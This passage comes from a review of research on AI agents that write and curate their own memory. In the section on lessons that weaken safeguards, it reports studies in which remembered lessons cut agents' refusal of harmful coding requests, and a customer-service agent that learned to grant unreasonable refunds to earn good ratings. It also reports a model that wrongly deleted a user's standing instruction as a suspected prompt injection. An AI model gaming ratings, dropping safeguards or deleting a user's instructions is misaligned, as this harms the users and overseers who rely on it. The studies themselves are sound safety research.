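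The curated skills raised the agent's score by 20 points when it only had to open them, but by less than 5 when it had to search for them. Even when the skills were directly available, Claude opened all of them in only 49% of attempts, and in 31% when distractors were present. The best search method ranked about two-thirds of the relevant skills among its top five results. When two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, searched a collection without the curated skills, they scored slightly lower than they did with no skills.

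Liu and colleagues also argue that the curated skills come close to solution guides. For a task about finding flood days at river stations, one skill describes how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days. Such skills can contain nearly every step of a solution without breaking the ban on task-specific answers. A growing memory will seldom hold skills that match a task this closely unless the agent's tasks repeat.

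An agent can recover some of the lost benefit by exploring a task and rewriting the skills it has retrieved to suit that task, provided those skills are reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no purpose-made skills, retrieving and refining public skills raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects have a small playbook, an instruction file such as AGENTS.md that a coding agent reads before starting work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared files that a project's developers had committed with files that models wrote after reading the project's code. They ran four combinations of model and agent software on 138 tasks from 12 projects and used tests to score the finished code.

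Developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points over having no file, and model-written files lowered it by 2. Neither difference is statistically reliable. If the files had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 21% and 37% of the time. The evidence that developers' files do better than model-written ones is stronger. If the two kinds worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 3.8% of the time. On a separate set of 300 tasks without developers' files, model-written files lowered success by only 0.5 points.

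The agents did follow the files. They used a package manager called uv about 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The files also led them to run more tests and read more code, which raised costs without a clear gain in success. Model-written files increased costs by an average of 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other. Most of these files contained overviews of the project's structure, but such overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

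Files from stronger models were no better overall. When two weaker models used them instead of their own, scores rose by 2 points on one benchmark and fell by 3 on the other. Like SkillsBench, this experiment compares authors, because the models wrote their files without attempting any tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured only whether the code passed its tests, but developers often write such files to enforce conventions that tests don't check. They recommend keeping the files short and measuring their effect before adopting them.

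### What human review costs and catches

SkillsBench gives some idea of how long careful review takes. A maintainer spent at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed the automated checks, and the project accepted 87 of 400 submissions. Besides reading the submissions, the reviewers ran agents with and without the skills. Reviewing a single lesson would take less time, because the SkillsBench reviewers had to check a whole task with its data and tests.

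But even quick reviews add up. An agent that completes ten tasks a day and writes three lessons after each, the most ReasoningBank allows per attempt, produces 30 lessons a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take two and a half hours a day. For comparison, Skill∞ used an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens to optimize one skill. Most of the input was text the model had already processed, which costs less to process than new text.

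Most changes to instruction files get little scrutiny. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 proposed changes in 2,246 popular software projects. About 72% received no substantive comment on the instruction file from a person or an AI reviewer. The true share may be higher, since the sample excluded changes with no review comments. Most of the files were part of a larger change, usually one that included code, which divided the reviewers' attention.

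People who did comment raised points that AI reviewers rarely made, such as whether a rule was true, up to date or needed at all. Yang and colleagues checked 1,987 comments against the code, the discussion and later edits, and rejected only 25 as mistaken. They then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the full project. The AI reviewers found 1.3% to 3.9% of the problems that people had raised. These figures understate what the AI reviewers can do because they exclude valid problems that people had missed.

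The study shows that people's comments are usually sound, but it doesn't measure how many bad rules they overlook, because the researchers did not plant any harmful rules. The complete_task rule that Pham and colleagues traced would be hard to catch, since it sounds like good practice and only test results exposed the damage. A reviewer who knew AppWorld well might object to it, but one who judged it on its wording probably would not.

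### Logs, read-only stores and rollback

If reviewers can't catch every bad lesson in advance, they need a way to find and undo the damage later. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) argues that users should be able to see and remove what an agent remembers, because a memory that applies rules automatically will also apply stale or mistaken ones.

Commercial systems now include some of these controls. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memories are files that developers can inspect and edit. An audit log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or redact an entry. A company can also make a shared store read-only and have agents write to a separate store for each user.

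In the warehouse example, the operator could use a log of this kind to trace "add one hour to the customer's time" to the Lisbon session. If the system also recorded which lessons were in the context during each attempt, the operator could find the Helsinki episode and remove it too. Rolling back to the day before the Lisbon delivery would remove both, but it would also erase every good lesson learned since. A read-only shared store would have confined the rule to one customer's or one user's notes. None of these controls detects that the rule is wrong, so someone still has to notice that a van arrived late.

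*MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that helps developers see how an agent uses its memories. After each turn, it marks each memory in the context as violated, not applicable, having shaped the agent's actions, or having no visible effect. A developer can correct a memory while the agent works, or enforce a rule so that the agent cannot remove it. In a worked example, a developer has the agent record payments in whole cents, and the audit later shows that this rule shaped the agent's code.

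A separate branch of the same agent performs the audit, so the agent is in effect judging itself. The audit also measures influence rather than benefit, so the complete_task rule would correctly count as having shaped the agent's actions on many tasks, whether or not those tasks succeeded.

### Lessons that raise scores and weaken safeguards

A lesson can help an agent complete its tasks and still make it behave worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that wrote strategies from its own attempts at fixing software bugs. After three rounds, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code with the strategies in its context, compared with 99.4% without them. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, although its weights had not changed.

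They also simulated a customer-service agent whose users rated each conversation. The agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had started to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A filter that used ratings as its outcome signal would have accepted this lesson.

In a further test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, linking shortcuts with past success. In one medical case, an agent with such a memory offered a gunshot victim reassurance and breathing exercises. Seven models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average with these memories, and never without memory. The researchers designed the memories to tempt the models, so this rate measures how readily models follow such lessons, not how often agents write them.

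Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found similar effects when they filled memories only with experience from harmless tasks. They used Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, in which the model normally judges its own attempts. With Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks.

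To rule out longer context as the cause of the change, a control experiment replaced ReasoningBank's lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The figures below are the percentages of harmful web requests the agents carried out.

| Model | No memory | Extra instructions of equal length | Lessons from harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 38 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
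| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 49 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 41 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 68 | 79 |

The lessons therefore caused most of the increase in unsafe responses. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that lessons from completed tasks describe how to proceed and almost never when to stop. Some lessons were general procedures, such as opening a container and putting something in it. Others involved actions that are dangerous only in certain settings, such as lighting a flame. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe. Part of the increase occurred because the agents became more competent, rather than more willing to carry out unsafe requests. On household tasks, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses occurred mainly because the memory had fixed a formatting problem that previously stopped the agent from completing the request.

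Most of the filters in earlier sections would keep these lessons, because they help with the tasks the filters measure. A randomized test like the one by Pham and colleagues would also keep them, unless its practice tasks included requests the agent should refuse. Human review has a similar weakness. A reviewer would probably object to a lesson that recommends refunds in exchange for good ratings, but has no reason to object to one about opening a container. The harm appears when an agent facing a harmful request receives many harmless lessons, so reading the entries one by one is unlikely to reveal it.

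Detecting this kind of harm requires separate safety tests, with and without the memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) attributes an unsafe response to the memory only if the same agent responds safely without it and the unsafe content can be traced to something retrieved. *MemEvoBench* (2026) provides test material for seven domains that mixes correct and misleading memories and adds simulated feedback from biased users. In one example, an agent remembers caffeine as a headache remedy because a user confirmed that it worked.

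Attempts to repair the damage have partly succeeded. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues let agents store lessons from requests they had refused. The agents then carried out fewer harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones.

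## Whether stronger models curate their memory better

A more capable model might need less human review, which would help if people cannot review every lesson. Many of the experiments described so far used small or older models, so some failures of self-filtering may be due to weak models rather than a limit of the method.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares several generations of Claude models and divides an agent's memory into four layers. Logs hold the raw episodes. Notes hold the observations, rules and plans that Claude considered worth keeping. A wiki gathers what Claude knows about each topic in linked pages. Preloaded material is a short text that the software places in the context at the start of every session, so Claude doesn't have to search for it. Anthropic keeps this layer small because a wrong note there enters every session.

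When Claude writes a note during a task, it has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic therefore adds an offline review called dreaming. Between sessions, Claude rereads its logs, corrects notes that conflict with them, merges duplicates, builds wiki pages and chooses what to preload. Dreaming is a form of consolidation, which made GPT-5.4's lessons faulty even when they came from correct solutions. But dreaming keeps the original logs, so a later review can return to them.

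### Guesses and checked rules

Anthropic tested note-taking on a database task from Continual Learning Bench, a different benchmark from the CL-bench with the fictional legal system. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database, and each question begins in a new session. After each response, Claude sees the correct answer and can write to a memory folder that later sessions can read, so it knows whether it was right when it decides what to save.

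A model that gets a question wrong can form a hypothesis about the mistake, test it, and store the result as a rule. Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped at the hypothesis, and its folder filled with scattered files of unverified guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labeled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections when it was wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete all three steps. Most of its entries contained a rule and the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about pitfalls.

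The newer Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also stored checked rules. The table shows average rewards on the task.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

All three models reached similar scores with memory, but the newer two gained less because they started higher. Their smaller gains therefore do not mean that they wrote worse notes. The similar final scores may also mean that the task leaves little room for improvement above that level.

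Sonnet 4.6 did poorly partly because it read its memory before answering less than half the time, whereas Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. When Anthropic prompted Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its hypotheses explicitly, its score nearly doubled.

More specific instructions could make memory less useful. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both benefited from memory when Anthropic told them only that a memory folder was available, but lost most of that benefit when it told them to record only failures. That instruction probably made them discard confirmed rules and answers that would have helped later. ReasoningBank also got most of its gain from lessons drawn from successes. The result shows that these models chose what to record better than one poor rule did, but not that they would choose better than any rule.

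### Better notes or better play

Anthropic also had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a long game in which the player earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model could read and write files in a memory folder. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file, and had earned four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it came across. The game kept changing, so these records went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its effort reading them. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making any moves in the game.

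Fable 5 did not store information that the screen shows every turn, such as the player's money and position. It stored strategies, route directions, plans for gym battles, and rules it considered tested. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

Some of Fable 5's tests were weak. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next try. It then stored the change as something to do after three or more failures in a row. The success was real, but it is weak evidence for the rule, because catching a creature depends partly on chance and the next attempt might have worked anyway.

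Both models had a memory folder, so the badge counts don't show whether better notes or better play made the difference. *On getting unstuck*, an essay about Claude's eventual completion of the game, describes memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision all improving steadily together. The software around the model can also affect the results, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an online discussion of Claude's runs, notes that it changed over time. Some changes removed help, such as a second copy of Claude that tried to keep the player from getting stuck. Nobody knows for certain how earlier models would have done with the later version.

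A model may also have learned about the game in training. qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* reports that Fable 5 wrote down an item called Oak's Parcel 141 turns before the item appeared in *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game. Some of a model's useful notes may therefore come from guides in its training data rather than from its own experience.

A small number of files does not guarantee good notes either. qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* describes an earlier Anthropic comparison in which Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps and was still stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges after the same number of steps. Sonnet 3.5 wrote far fewer files than Sonnet 3.7 later did, but two of them were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon.

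### A misplaced building

One of Anthropic's Pokémon runs shows how dreaming can correct an error. To reach Cerulean City, the player must cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way drop that sends the player back to the earlier road. Claude used the Pokémon Center near the mountain as its landmark.

Claude recorded the building as being on the east side, but it stands on the west side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that the mountain was behind it and marked Mt. Moon as finished. A few steps later, it fell down the drop. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude attributed the fall to walking too far west and left the note unchanged, even though the fall was evidence against it.

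Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the error. Claude compared its notes with the session logs, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City. In the run that kept the wrong note, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to the previous city and never reached Cerulean.

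Dreaming could correct the error because the logs contained the game's responses as well as Claude's beliefs. A review of Claude's statements alone would have found repeated support for the wrong location. Dreaming gave the model no new information, but it allowed the model to reconsider evidence it had misinterpreted during play. The demonstration covers one known error, so it does not show how often dreaming finds mistakes or introduces new ones.

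The same kind of review might help the booking agent from the warehouse example. Its Lisbon log includes the help page, which gives all times in Berlin time. Comparing the rule "add one hour" with that page could reveal the error, even though the tool accepted both bookings. If the agent had guessed the correct Lisbon time without opening the help page, the logs might contain nothing that contradicted the rule.

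A program can perform part of this check. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that works out the rules of unfamiliar games and stores them as scripts. It can run each script against the recorded history, and a mismatch means the rule needs revision. The agent receives no reward while it plays, but the recorded history is outside evidence of how the game behaves.

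Anthropic also used dreaming to organize documents. Opus 5 agents built a wiki from about 350,000 files belonging to a software company that Anthropic had acquired, checking claims against the original files. When Claude answered 25 questions using only the wiki, its answers met 13% of the grading criteria after 2 dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. Its answers met 53% when it used search without the wiki and 61% when it used both.

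The benefit of a wiki depended on the task. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, where a single file often contained the answer, the wiki gave no clear advantage. In one case, Claude expanded the material instead of condensing it, turning 115 kilobytes of documents into 203 kilobytes of wiki pages.

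Instructions also affected the quality of the wiki. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on that wiki included only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed its failures and changed the instructions so that a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word. The next brief included more of the required facts. Claude found this improvement itself, but it had failures on a graded task to learn from.

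### Wiping the memory of an identical agent

The Pokémon comparison changes both the player and the notes. A cleaner test compares an agent that keeps its memory with the same agent when its memory is wiped between tasks. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends this test to companies because an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them.

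Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* uses this comparison in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and the database task that Anthropic used. Its leaderboard reports each system's gain over that baseline. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's strategy, that an agent can discover only over several tasks. In the benchmark's tests, agents often overfitted to what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they knew. Leaving earlier experience in the context worked better than the dedicated memory systems tested there.

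That last result shows why an agent with curated memory needs to be compared with more than a wiped agent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also calls for comparisons with an agent that sees its full history and with one that gets the same amount of computation. These comparisons help show whether a gain comes from careful curation or from raw records or extra attempts.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested memory on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one colored grid into another. In the main test, an agent sees 25 puzzles eight times each, with a new input every time. It can request worked demonstrations and submit answers, which the benchmark marks only as correct or incorrect. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer or demonstration and 16 points for failing the puzzle.

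The saving from memory is

*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

where *U*₀ is the average cost for the agent with its memory wiped and *U* the average cost with its memory intact. If the wiped agent spends 4 points per puzzle and the other spends 3, *S* is 0.25. An agent that remembers a puzzle's rule should pay almost nothing when the puzzle returns.

The table shows the savings on new versions of puzzles the agents had already seen. The first three columns of results are for general agent software, where the model decides what to store. "Expert guidance" was an instruction to the model to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. The last two columns are for simpler systems that use a fixed procedure to select what to store.

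| Model | Software as supplied | Told to save liberally | Expert guidance | Demonstrations saved automatically | Programs saved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No measurable saving | 0.42 | 0.62 to 0.72 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, harder puzzles | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.92 |

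Luna's 0.42 came from one software package, prime-agent. With two other packages, telling Luna to save liberally did not reliably get it to save. The range for expert guidance covers all three packages. Kimi's 0.11 is too small to distinguish from chance.

Expert guidance helped the three more capable models but not Qwen, so a model needs some ability to follow such guidance to benefit from it. But capability alone did not lead Luna or Kimi to save useful notes. In prime-agent, a note carried over to later sessions only if the model marked it as global. The instructions explained this, but Luna never marked a note as global.

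Some failures came from the software. GLM kept a written rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent placed only six notes in the context and chose them before it had information about which puzzle was next. The right rule reached GLM on only 40 of 154 returns. Some of prime-agent's tools also failed to load in these runs, so its results may understate what it can do.

None of the memory methods built on agent software produced a measurable saving on 100 puzzles the agents had never seen. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM produced a saving of 0.29, which fits the argument that notes in a frozen model do not amount to learning. But part of that gain came from Qwen learning to operate the agent software, which it did badly before training.

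A test on simple video games separates the effect of memory from playing skill more clearly than the Pokémon comparison does. Kimi solved 25.8% of the levels on its own and 65.8% with the agent software. When Lenton and colleagues wiped the agent's memory before every level, it still solved 65.8%, so the improvement did not come from notes saved on earlier levels.

Stronger models may also have less need for curated notes. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues that notes discard details before anyone knows which ones will matter, and proposes letting the agent search its complete logs when a task arrives. Kumar reports that this approach matched or beat specialized memory systems and worked better with more capable models, and that dreaming added nothing to it for strong models. The article appears on the blog of Hatchery, a software company, and promotes its own memory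 design, so the claim needs independent tests. Anthropic's wiki results suggest the opposite for questions that draw on many documents, although those documents were not logs of an agent's experience.

### Better judgement or better use of feedback

Newer Claude models keep better notes on the database task, for at least two possible reasons. They may have become better at filtering their own work, or they may make better use of the outcome signals and answers they receive. In the second case, much of their advantage would disappear without those signals and answers.

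Anthropic's examples of factual correction fit the second explanation. The database task revealed the correct answers, the Pokémon logs contained the game's responses, and the agents that built the wiki could consult the original documents. Sonnet 4.6 received the same kind of feedback as Opus 5 but stored untested guesses, so the models differed in how they used the evidence. Lu and colleagues' tests of self-checking give little reason to expect the same improvement without feedback, because models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. However, those tests used older models.

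The first explanation has better support for judgments about whether a note is useful than for judgments about whether it is true. Fable 5 could tell without a verdict that its position on the map was not worth storing, because the game displayed it on every turn. A model that understands its task better can make more such choices without outside help.

Even so, capable models can make mistakes about what to keep. In *Evaluating memory in production agents*, a test by Letta, which sells memory software, Sonnet 5 misidentified a legitimate standing instruction in its memory as a likely prompt injection (text an attacker plants to control a model) and permanently deleted the instruction.

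Stronger models may also gain more from memory because they are better at reading notes. Lenton and colleagues tested this by having GLM play the puzzles and write notes for the weaker Qwen. Without expert guidance of its own, Qwen saved only 0.01 to 0.06 with GLM's notes. When both models had the guidance, Qwen saved 0.34 with GLM's notes, less than half of the 0.74 that GLM saved with them, so much of the notes' value depended on which model read them.

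A direct test would repeat the database task without revealing the correct answers and compare each model with a copy whose memory is wiped. If Opus 5.5 still gained much more from memory than Sonnet 4.6, better self-filtering would be a plausible explanation. Also giving each model the other's notes would show how much of the difference came from writing better notes and how much from using notes better.
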